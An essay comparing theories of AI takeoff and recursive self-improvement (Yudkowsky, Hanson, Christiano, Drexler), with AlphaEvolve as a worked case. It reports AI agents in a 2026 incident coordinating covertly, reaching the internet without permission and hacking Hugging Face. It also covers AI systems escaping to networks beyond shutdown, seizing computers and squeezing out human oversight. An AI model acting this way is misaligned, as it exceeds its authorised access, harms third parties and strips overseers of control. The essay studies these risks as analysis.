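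He discussed several things that could slow them down, including a shortage of computers for experiments. He also worried that AI companies were protecting their research secrets badly, so he didn't assume the leader would keep its gains.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, follows an invented company called OpenBrain month by month. At one stage OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million coders at normal speed. Progress in algorithms becomes only about four times as fast. Later OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, the equivalent of 15 million researchers, and progress becomes about 50 times as fast. *AI 2027* attributes the gap between the added labor and the faster progress mainly to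 the limited supply of computers for running experiments.

Chinese spies also steal the parameters of Agent-2, an earlier OpenBrain model, which helps a rival stay competitive. The scenario's dates have since changed, including in an April 2026 update, but the new dates don't affect who would do the improving.

### Where the millions come from

Using a calculation that needs only two numbers, Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of "at least millions of top human researchers". Leading AI companies currently employ thousands.

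Models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10^13 tokens a day. They equate about 500,000 tokens with a researcher's working day, based on a test in which models worked on AI research problems in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of 20 million researchers. The 500,000 figure is rough, so they allow for it being ten times too high or too low.

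The estimate assumes that the company devotes all its capacity for running models to research, though much of that capacity would otherwise serve customers. The last column below shows the estimate if only a tenth went to research.

| Tokens per researcher-day | Researchers, using all capacity | Researchers, using a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 200 million | 20 million |
| 500,000 | 20 million | 2 million |
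| 5 million | 2 million | 200,000 |

The estimate assumes that the AI reaches expert level at AI research and costs about as much to run as today's models. No current model fully meets the first condition. If the first expert-level model cost a hundred times as much to run as today's models, the figure in the middle row would fall from 20 million to 200,000.

Even then, the table measures labour rather than discoveries. Chan and colleagues note that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work or struggle to divide a problem into parts, and that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. In *AI 2027*, too, progress speeds up by less than the workforce grows.

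The estimate also doesn't show that one developer would pull ahead. A rival with equally good models and half the computers would have half as many AI researchers, which could still be millions. To get far ahead, the leader must use its AI researchers to build a better or cheaper model and keep the benefit to itself.

Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. Suppose the leader's costs fell at those rates and it kept every saving secret. If a rival with the same computing power reached the leader's starting point three months later, the leader's AI workforce would by then be 1.7 to 5.5 times the size of the rival's. That's a valuable lead, but a rival with more computing power might make up the difference. For a gap as large as the one Yudkowsky describes, progress would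 have to speed up a great deal as the AI improved.

### Is a fleet of copies one system?

Copies of a model share their parameters, so their developer can train a better version once and replace all of them. That is a large advantage over a human workforce, where each new employee must be trained separately. The copies also run on computers with one owner, who can assign their tasks, read their results and shut them down. They resemble the AIs for which Yudkowsky made an exception in 2008, those that share code and are designed to exchange what they learn.

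Copies of a model don't automatically share experience, however. When one copy discovers something during a task, the others learn of it only if that copy passes it on or the company includes it in later training. Reading each message takes time, and two copies with the same parameters may spend a week making the same mistake.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that a thousand scientists who read all the papers in a field and talk to one another are not like one scientist who has read them all and can connect their contents directly, because words carry too little information between minds. By that standard, a fleet that communicates through messages is much closer to the thousand scientists, so we can learn little from the comparison with apes about the benefit of adding more copies. The comparison applies better when the fleet trains a smarter model, because then every copy gets a better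 brain.

A large enough AI might have to split into parts with their own goals because it couldn't move information quickly enough to act as a whole. Yudkowsky includes this possibility in the global extreme he describes, but doubts it. He argues that people have selfish goals because of how we evolved, while the cells of a brain and the members of an insect colony share a genetic interest and cooperate well. Copies of a model could be more like the colony, although copies with different tasks might still compete for computers or report success on their own part at the expense of the whole.

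Even if the copies cooperated well, they might not serve their owner. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on security tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Many copies of an AI system could produce an intelligence explosion within one company without forming a single mind, but it would stay within the company only while the copies ran on the company's computers. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might establish themselves elsewhere, in networks that are hard to shut down, and the company could then lose control of both the work and the gains.

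## Hanson's case that improvement is spread across the economy

Robin Hanson doubts that one company's AI would get very far ahead of everyone else's. He accepts that AI could make the whole economy grow much faster. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes him as writing that the issue is "the relative rate of growth of one AI system" compared with the rest of the world. He finds it hard to believe that a single machine, using a tiny fraction of the world's resources, could go within weeks from losing to one person with ordinary tools to taking over the planet.

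### Thousands of small improvements

Hanson argued this against Yudkowsky in 2008, and again in a 2014 review of Bostrom's book. By "intelligence" he means the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many kinds of task. People are good at so many of them because the brain contains a large stock of well-honed parts, which he calls *modules*, and most tasks use several. Programmers have spent decades building up a similar stock of software modules. From there, his argument runs roughly like this:

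1. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules.
2. Improving them is mostly detailed work, because a module that works in one setting often breaks in another. No single discovery improves them all.
3. Innovators all over the world do this work, and they usually sell access to their results. The sales pay for their next project, and the buyers build on what they bought.
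4. A small project that wants to outgrow the world must therefore innovate faster than everyone else combined, at nearly everything.

Hanson agrees that better software makes it easier to write better software. But if that feedback helps programmers outside a project nearly as much as those inside it, the project gains little advantage. The project can keep its discoveries secret, but then it loses the income from selling them.

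A small project gains little by keeping its improvements secret. Suppose the world makes 100 equally useful improvements a month, and the project makes one of them, keeps it secret and buys the other 99. It gains 100 improvements a month while its rivals gain 99. If it made half of all the improvements, it would gain 100 while its rivals gained 50, but by then it would have reached something like Bostrom's crossover, and Hanson asks how it could get that far.

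Hanson worked as an AI researcher for nine years and says he never saw the choice of overall design make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. Good ideas mostly had to wait until hardware was cheap enough to run them. He also doubts that a project could specialise in innovation itself, because he doesn't expect much useful general theory of innovation. The project would instead have to get better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

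Hanson compares believers in a single superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful, and that it involves iron and coal. This person might imagine a blacksmith building an industry alone and using it to make the whole town submit. Real industry required thousands of inventions and was spread across thousands of places.

The comparison with industry works well for how people create a technology, but less well for who can own it afterwards. No blacksmith could have kept all of industry in his workshop, but software is much easier to gather in one place, so a company could own a system that depended on the work of millions of people elsewhere.

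Hanson makes one exception, for brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer simulations of particular human brains. An emulation that almost works isn't very useful, so the final step could bring a sudden gain. It would copy a lot of existing human intelligence into machines at once, without anybody having to invent it piece by piece.

### UberTool and Engelbart

In the book that he and Yudkowsky made from their 2008 debate, Hanson starts from the fact that people use tools to improve other tools. Sometimes tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. If the loop is short and each tool helps a lot, the whole set can improve quickly for a while. Such bursts usually end, and Hanson counts at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

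Hanson imagines a company, UberTool Corp, that claims to have found an especially good set of tools and asks investors for millions of dollars. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, continuing until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

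Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need something as important as the arrival of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought farming was too low a standard. He therefore shared Hanson's scepticism about ordinary companies, and their disagreement depends almost entirely on whether self-improving AI is as important as those developments.

The closest real attempt that Hanson knew of was by the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968, he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. He understood very early which technology mattered and what many of its tools would look like, and he led a skilled team for years.

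But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. The team's tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also require "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community". He asks why we should expect a small team of AI minds to get far ahead of the rest of the world if Engelbart couldn't.

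Yudkowsky explained this by "recursivity", his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. Engelbart's engineers had better screens and documents, but unlike a self-improving AI, they still had to think with the same brains. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage than people with tools.

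Engelbart's case is good evidence that a loop of tools improving tools can be weak while people do most of the work, but it is much less informative about a loop in which the tools do nearly all of it.

### What Yudkowsky denies

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed surprisingly well about which facts mattered. Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap widens when competitors have very different resources, when early wins help with later ones, and when designs depend on a few crucial choices. Leaks, shared standards and firms that need one another's products narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added others, including how much the competitors' designs differ.

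Hanson found the historical trend reassuring. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much smaller gaps between competitors. He thought the gaps had shrunk mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky pointed out that some resources can't be shared the way designs can. For example, an AI that took over all the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

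Yudkowsky disagreed with nearly every step of Hanson's argument. He denied that intelligence is mostly a collection of separate skills. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts him saying that a system with human-like performance in just one difficult field would be like a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. Reaching that performance would take so much general ability that the system could do many other things too. If he is right, a project might improve thousands of skills by improving whatever produces them.

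He also denies that progress has to come from thousands of small insights. In 2011 he guessed that about ten insights separated existing AI from superhuman AI, and that perhaps only one or two of them were really important. Hanson thought that a few insights were large and a great many were small, and that AI's history gave little reason to count on the large ones.

Hanson replied to the comparison between apes and people that we owe our success to accumulated culture. He thinks that if a group of humans with improved brains were put in a forest, cut off from everyone else, the rest of us would still outcompete them. Yudkowsky took the opposite view, arguing that other species had been learning for millions of years longer than humans and still lost to the one with the right kind of brain.

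The remaining dispute is about trade. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky allows that AIs might sell most of their discoveries, just as Stephen King sells his novels because hundreds of thousands of buyers are worth more to him than one private copy. But selling makes sense only if the seller gains more from the money than from being the sole user. An AI could turn down a billion dollars for a discovery that would quickly make it far more powerful than its rivals, because it would gain more by using the discovery first.

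A discovery that adds only 1% is usually worth selling, so Hanson's market keeps working unless some of the insights are very large.

Yudkowsky moved "significantly" towards taking a distributed explosion seriously in response to Hanson's arguments and the example of open-source chess programs, which had improved faster because their developers shared methods. He also conceded that the outcome might be close enough for policy to decide it.

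However, Hanson warned that a distributed explosion among AIs could leave people out. AIs with similar designs could trade improvements that nobody can install in a human brain. People would then be like a poor country that misses out on growth elsewhere because its laws keep out foreign investment. Hanson's argument doesn't rule this out, because a market can spread gains among its members without spreading them to everyone else.

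### Christiano's faster version

By the time of the next long debate, brain emulation had made little progress, while machine learning had advanced a great deal. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor in arguing for gradual takeoff, though Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build than the powerful AI itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. That version would already be extremely useful, so people would put it to work, and the economy would be changing rapidly before the more powerful system arrived.

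He proposed a test for this. He expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and to double over eight years before it doubles over two. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. Output now takes roughly 25 years to double.

Christiano took this possibility seriously partly because growth has sped up before. In *Hyperbolic growth*, he lists estimates of how long successive doublings of world output took. The first after 0 AD took about 1,000 years, the second about 600, and the next three 200, 100 and 40. The shortest took 15 years and ended in 1975. This long record makes further acceleration easier to believe, although doublings have become longer since 1975.

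Whether growth passes the test depends heavily on how fast AI output rises. A calculation in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* puts the dividing line at roughly a tripling each year, assuming that AI output simply adds to human output. In the table below, human output stays at 100.

| Yearly growth in AI output | World output when the first one-year doubling begins | World output four years earlier | Passes Christiano's test? |
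|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 200 | 101 | Yes, if human output grows slightly |
| 5 times | 133 | 100 | No |
| 10 times | 113 | 100 | No |

AI output grows smoothly in every row, but when it increases tenfold each year, it goes from almost nothing to most of the economy too quickly for a four-year doubling to happen first.

The takeoff Christiano calls "slow" could take only five years, with a four-year doubling followed at once by a one-year doubling. AI Impacts compares his test with Bostrom's categories, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Christiano also expects an intelligence explosion. He has suggested that AI efficiency might double every year under human researchers, every six months once AI does most of the work, and then at still shorter intervals.

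Hanson predicts slower change mainly because he expects the technology to arrive later. In 2014 he thought ordinary software might take centuries to rival human abilities, and in the earlier debate he had considered emulations only slightly more likely than hand-written AI to arrive first. But he thought the economy might double in a month to a year once emulations existed. Christiano expects an explosion without emulations, from the sort of AI research that companies already do.

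The test doesn't directly measure where the improvement happens. Christiano's description of slow takeoff covers acceleration across the broader economy "or a large firm", and world output could double in four years while one company earned most of the gains. His view counts as a distributed one because he also expects companies to be able to share AI-made improvements much as they share research now, and AI research to be just one of many important uses of AI. A company that could automate its researchers would operate among others using similar systems for everything else.

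### Could something 95% as good have 10% of the effect?

In his reply to this argument (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky accepts that powerful AI will have predecessors but denies that a predecessor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. An hour before the Chicago reactor became self-sustaining, the pile was almost self-sustaining but was of little use as a source of power. Chimpanzees have most of our brain design but have not got 10% of the way to the Moon.

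Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, so simple, valuable changes went unmade for a very long time. AI companies are looking for such changes, so they should find them early, while their systems are still weak. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. Opening one would produce an enormous jump in sales, but few real companies would overlook such an easy gain.

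Yudkowsky agreed that AI might develop differently because developers are aiming for general ability. But brains that evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting other people turned out to be able to build nuclear plants. He took this as evidence that a small change in design can make many skills possible at once, whether or not anyone is looking for it.

The same disagreement came up over self-improvement. Christiano argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. He expects that when AI takes over most of the work from people, progress will be only about as fast as before, since a much faster AI would have taken over sooner. This argument is persuasive if AI's research ability rises gradually, but it fails if the last missing part turns a nearly useless system into a very good one.

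Some past inventions became powerful gradually, while others were powerful from the start. Early steam engines pumped water inefficiently long before anyone built one that could pull a train. The first atomic bombs destroyed cities, even though later bombs were far more powerful. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls trading such examples "reference class tennis". Neither side can win the argument this way without knowing which kind of invention AI is.

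*Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* is a more recent defence of Yudkowsky's side. It asks gradualists to name an obstacle that would let AI do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. That is a fair question for Christiano, and one possible answer is a shortage of computing power for experiments.

Yudkowsky also rejected world output as a measure. An AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but trials and approvals would take as long as before. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until a powerful AI abruptly killed everyone. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also objects to measuring takeoff speed by output. These are good reasons not to rely too much on the test. But slow regulators could keep output down while twenty companies had equally powerful AI, so a failed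 test wouldn't show that Yudkowsky was right about a single winner.

### How the predictions have aged

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) reviewed the 2008–2013 debate for predictions that later events could test, and gave Hanson a slightly better record overall. Some comments beneath it dispute the scores, with good reason in at least one case.

Yudkowsky was most clearly right about Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world into a database by hand. Hanson thought it was promising and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought it had almost no chance, and today's models work without it. He was also right that AI would come before brain emulations. The breadth of modern models also supports his view, since one network can write code, translate and answer questions about law without a separately engineered module for each. He has since claimed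 that he underestimated how broad a single network's abilities would become, though the 2023 review found no clear prediction of such breadth in the debate.

Language models' reliance on shared human text largely supports Hanson's case. He had said that AI would need the knowledge people had accumulated, and language models learn from an enormous quantity of it. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games. But a program can learn Go by playing against itself because the game has exact rules and a clear winner, and Hanson had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. The more general systems still started from human writing. Several developers could collect much the same writing, so it gave none of them a large advantage.

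The very large budgets needed to build the best models count strongly against Yudkowsky's view. In 2008 he estimated that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996. Hanson thought hardware mattered much more. One commenter on the review noted that between 2012 and 2020, better methods made training 44 times as efficient by one measure, while the computing power used in a large training run rose more than 10,000-fold. Better methods didn't remove the need for huge computers. The expense also counts against Hanson's picture, because only a few organisations can afford to build the best models, and the scoring doesn't reflect this.

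The review came out in Hanson's favor on whether AIs can share what they learn. He had predicted that AI designs would converge, just as steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail gave way to standard technologies, and most developers did settle on one type of neural network, the transformer. A better way of training transformers can now help with text, speech and images. Commenters objected that developers still train most new models from scratch. Averaging two models' parameters can combine some of their knowledge, but only if the models share the early part of their training. Hanson seems right about sharing methods, but it seems to be an open question how far AIs can share learned content.

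Several companies now compete near the front, which doesn't fit a single project far ahead of the world or look much like Hanson's broad market of innovators. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) describes two or three labs consolidating into an oligopoly with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. According to the essay, self-improvement is real but unlikely to lead to a fast takeoff. Christiano's view fits the current competition better than either man's position in 2008, since he expected large labs with large computing budgets to build the leading systems and sell access to them widely.

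Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected general AI to come from training a fairly simple network on human writing with vast amounts of computing power. Hanson expected it to come from emulations and hand-built stores of knowledge, and Yudkowsky from a few deep insights that would need little hardware. But Yudkowsky could still be right about what happens when AI does nearly all the research, because that hasn't happened yet. Christiano's prediction is also untested, because world output hasn't yet doubled within four years.

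## Drexler's case that AI improves through the tools and results it produces

Hanson's tools improved other tools, but people did most of the work. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, describes a similar loop in which AI does more and more of the work. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) calls automating research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. He doesn't expect a self-improving machine to be at the centre of it.

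### Services that build services

Drexler treats AI as a collection of *services*, each of which uses limited resources to do a limited task, such as translating a document or planning a route for a self-driving car. He calls his theory *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS, because he expects the collection to cover more and more tasks until it can do everything people can do, at a superhuman level.

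AI services can also develop new services. Suppose a customer wants a service that nobody has built. Some services interpret the request and ask questions about it, others propose designs, and others build and test the new service. Once it is in use, others monitor and upgrade it. The collection of services can therefore gain new abilities, which is most of what people want from a general intelligence.

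Drexler separates developing a system from using it. A translation program doesn't need to be able to build AI. Its developer can use far more computing power to build the program than the program needs to translate a text, and can test it thoroughly before release. The developer can also pool experience from every copy. A company that makes self-driving cars could learn from millions of miles of driving a day, while each car's software stays fixed between updates.

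His argument that AI will speed up AI research is short:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, a bit at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will speed up those parts too.

The argument depends almost entirely on its first step, which Drexler assumes. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be good at choosing research questions can reject that step. But the argument doesn't require any particular pace or order, so AI research could speed up a great deal while some tasks remained out of reach. When Drexler wrote, programs were already searching for better training settings and network designs. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and he expected this to continue for some time.

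### The loop without a self

AI tools reduce the time or money that some part of research takes, so researchers can try more ideas. Some ideas lead to better components, such as algorithms, training methods or AI-written training data. People choose the components worth keeping and combine them into new systems. Some of those systems are research tools, which researchers use in the next round.

In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler gives an example from before the current boom. Training a neural network requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's errors. Researchers used to work out the formulas by hand for each family of models, which was slow and easy to get wrong. The program Theano and its successors automated this work. Far more people could then experiment with neural networks, and Drexler thinks this helped set off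 the deep learning revolution, along with large datasets and graphics chips.

Theano was ordinary software, so this was only an example of tools helping research. The process becomes recursive when the research also improves the tools, as when a language model writes code for experiments that lead to a better language model.

Drexler calls the process "friction reduction". He writes that removing one bottleneck gives a small gain, and removing all of them would mean a revolution. Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 40 to write code, 30 to run experiments, 20 to analyse the results and 10 for people to decide what to do. Cutting the coding time to zero would still leave 60 days, and doing the same for the experiments and analysis as well would leave 10.

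| Tasks that AI makes instant | Days left | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 times |
| Writing code | 60 | 1.7 times |
| Writing code and analysis | 40 | 2.5 times |
| Everything except people's decisions | 10 | 10 times |

Saving the last 30 days increases speed much more than saving the first 40. Progress could therefore look modest for years and then speed up sharply, even if AI took over the tasks at a steady rate.

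In Drexler's account, only the results have to persist from one round of improvement to the next. Researchers could retire every tool after one round and the loop would continue, as long as the tools' output had gone into the next set. Yudkowsky instead describes an AI that rewrites its own thinking and persists, smarter and with the same goals. Drexler writes that recursive improvement is "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents". He also thinks a self-transforming agent would be harder to build than a set of research tools, so he expects the tools to arrive first.

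The system as a whole can still become superhuman. In the later essay, Drexler argues that no single tool has to be general, because coordinating tools is a task that a tool can do. If a system could build whatever specialised tool a job required, it could handle almost any job, even if each of its parts did only a few things. He thinks it would be natural to call such a system "artificial, general, and intelligent".

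Drexler describes the improvement as happening in "distributed systems", meaning that many programs share the work. One company could still own all of them, and the explosion would then be contained within that company. His example of pooled driving data favours a large central developer, which can learn from more cars than a small one can.

### AlphaEvolve, from proposal to adoption

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a good example of the loop because it sped up part of the training of the language models it uses. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve* as a coding agent that improves programs by a kind of artificial evolution. A user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores attempts to improve it. Language models then propose changes, software runs and scores the results, and a database keeps promising versions for the models to build on.

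Google's engineers applied AlphaEvolve to a *kernel*, a small program written to run very efficiently on a particular kind of chip. This kernel multiplied large grids of numbers, called matrices, during the training of Google's Gemini models. It divided each multiplication into smaller blocks, called tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and many details of the chip, so engineers had to either search for a good size for every new shape or write rules for choosing one. They used AlphaEvolve to look for better rules.

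| Stage | What happened | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | The engineers picked the kernel and made running time the score | People |
| Proposal | Two Gemini 2.0 models, one fast and one more capable, wrote new rules for choosing tile sizes | The models |
| Testing | Software timed the proposals on Google's own AI chips | An automatic test that people had designed |
| Selection | The database offered earlier attempts back to the models as material | An algorithm that people had designed |
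| Final check | The rules were tried on matrix shapes held back from the search | A test that people had designed |
| Adoption | Google put the rules into production | People |

The matrix shapes came from real users of the kernel, and half were held back for the final check. AlphaEvolve could alter only the tiling, so the new rules could change the kernel's speed but not its output.

The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rules that experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of that time. This illustrates Drexler's point about single bottlenecks. Halving the length of a training run would take 69 successive savings of 1%.

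The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues say that automated experiments did in days what would have taken engineers several months. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineering time as "weeks". Both figures come from the developer, and they differ enough that I'd treat the speedup as real but its size as uncertain.

AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Engineers tested the rule in a simulator and then used it in all the data centres, where it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. They preferred the rule to a neural network trained by trial and error, partly because people could read, debug and predict a few lines of code. That preference fits Drexler's theory well. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, but other design software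 caught the same problem independently.

Novikov and colleagues call the gains to AlphaEvolve's own infrastructure and models "moderate", and say the feedback takes months. The two Gemini models didn't change while they worked on the kernel, but they produced code that made training their successors more efficient. Novikov and colleagues suggest that a natural next step would be to train new models to do unaided what the current ones can do only with AlphaEvolve's search. That would move some of the gain from the tools into the parameters of a successor model.

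People did more than the table suggests, because a good scoring program can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts in several fields spending many months working out which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Outside mathematicians also suggested most of the mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries in the original paper, and advised on how to pose them. AlphaEvolve only works on problems whose answers software can score, which excludes a good deal of science and probably much of the judgement involved in choosing research projects.

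But the division of labour isn't fixed. The models also wrote some of their own instructions, and AlphaEvolve did worse on a matrix problem when its developers turned this feature off.

Google did all the work on the kernel and was the first to benefit from it, but the general method has spread beyond the company. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve to other businesses, and Digital Today's *Google DeepMind releases one-year results for AlphaEvolve* reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of large models. If that figure is accurate, Klarna's proportional gain was much larger than Google's from the kernel, perhaps because Klarna's training code had more room for improvement.

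### Would one integrated agent do better?

Critics of Drexler mostly accept that tools can speed up research, but they doubt that a collection of limited services can compete with an AI that acts for itself.

The essayist Gwern gives the economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. When software speeds up the rest of a process, the people in it become the slow step. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can at most double the system's speed. In the invented research project, the ten days of human decisions cap the speedup at ten times. The better AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the person, even if the AI's decisions are somewhat worse.

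Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with help from computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people's contribution had shrunk to preparing openings. Chess has a clear winner, so everyone could see when people had stopped helping. It would be much harder to tell whether a human research director had stopped helping, so people might stay in charge for longer, or only in name.

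Gwern also argues that acting makes an AI more intelligent. An agent can decide which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next. It can also choose to only answer questions, so with enough experience it should be at least as good as a tool that can do nothing else.

Gwern's argument is strongest against the proposal it answered, in which AI only gives information and people approve and carry out every action. Drexler's services, however, include agents, and many of the activities on Gwern's list, such as choosing training settings and designing networks, are also on Drexler's list of research that AI can automate. The argument shows that AI research benefits from systems that choose and act, but not that the system making the choices must be the one being improved.

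Richard Ngo, who discussed the theory with Drexler several times, objects more directly in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argues that powerful services will be hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones will be hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. For example, while writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how an understanding service and an essay-writing service could share that work.

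He accepts that a good AI might have separate parts, but he objects to people deciding what each part does and how the parts connect, because systems that learn their own internal structure had already beaten hand-designed ones on simpler tasks. People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need similar abilities, it may be more efficient to build them once, in one system that can learn new tasks quickly.

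Something also has to combine the services. Ngo thinks an overseer that could do this for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans. That would make it much like the agent Drexler hoped to do without. Ngo also expects companies to remove people. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The separate services might then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value.

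### Drexler's answers

Drexler allows a service to be one large network whose inner workings people don't understand, as long as its developers control its computing power, its communication with other systems and whether it can change. This only partly answers Ngo's objection. Each service can learn its own internal structure, but people would still choose how services connect, and those choices might make the whole system worse.

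In the later essay, Drexler replies that the overseer's job of coordination is one more task. Ngo expected him to say that the overseer could itself be made up of limited services, and thought the real disagreement would then be whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one. I think Ngo is right about where they disagree, and neither of them could settle it by argument.

Drexler answers the worry that people would slow progress down by separating basic research from applications. Research into algorithms and training methods sets the pace of progress, and he thinks it could be fast and safe with relatively little human guidance. Applications need much more guidance, but providing it is part of developing them, since a developer has to find out what the users want. People can also monitor research without approving every step. In the invented example, they might spend their ten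 days setting the direction for twenty projects at once, or make their decisions while experiments were running.

This would remove much of the delay, but also much of the human role. If AI chooses which components to keep and how to combine them, people no longer take part in every round of the loop, though they still set the overall goals and decide what to release. Ngo could reasonably ask how long people would keep even those tasks.

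Drexler also sees little incentive to build self-transforming agents, because anyone with the technology to build one could more easily use it to provide services, including making new services. Ngo replies that people will eventually build unified agents, which will overtake the services because they will be more efficient internally and will try harder to improve themselves. The two largely agree on the danger of services merging into one system with an open-ended goal, which Ngo reports Drexler considered more relevant than other threats.

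In a footnote to the later essay, Drexler mentions the view that today's many AI systems will almost inevitably collapse into one powerful agent. He writes that people are making strenuous and "probably adequate" efforts to prevent this. His forecast therefore depends partly on what people choose to do. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

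### The agents of 2025 and 2026

Drexler's critics were right about how general a single model would become. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after his report, argues that he neglected *foundation models*, which developers train once on very broad data and then use for many tasks. It says the report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, though Drexler may not have meant this. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* thought AI was already heading towards "one huge system".

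AlphaEvolve's history supports the critics on this point. An earlier Google DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, specialised in finding faster ways to multiply matrices. AlphaEvolve uses general language models, yet it outperformed AlphaTensor at this task. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known for the previous 56 years. AlphaEvolve's direct predecessor, FunSearch, used small models trained only on code and got no benefit from larger ones, but AlphaEvolve did worse when its developers restricted it to a single small model.

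But the results were much worse when the developers removed the evolutionary search and kept giving the models the same starting program. The whole system could do things that its best model couldn't, as Drexler would expect.

The critics were also right that companies would want agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, says that laboratories are trying to make their AI act more independently because users want it. Consistent with this, Anthropic reports that its staff hand agents hours of work at a time. An agent given a limited task may still act outside it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had been assigned separate security tests. The break-in is strong evidence against Drexler's hope that services would stay within their tasks, but weaker evidence about how AI improves.

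Drexler's account has held up better on that question. When an agent at an AI company helps build the next model, it contributes code, experimental results or training data, and the company then trains the model. As of June 2026, Anthropic still needed people for this. The agents also rely on ordinary tools such as compilers and test programs.

None of this directly tests whether an integrated agent would do better AI research than an assembled set of services. A fair comparison would give both the same computing power and AI research problems. Companies' product choices are weaker evidence, because one general product may be easier to market and maintain even if specialised services would do better research.

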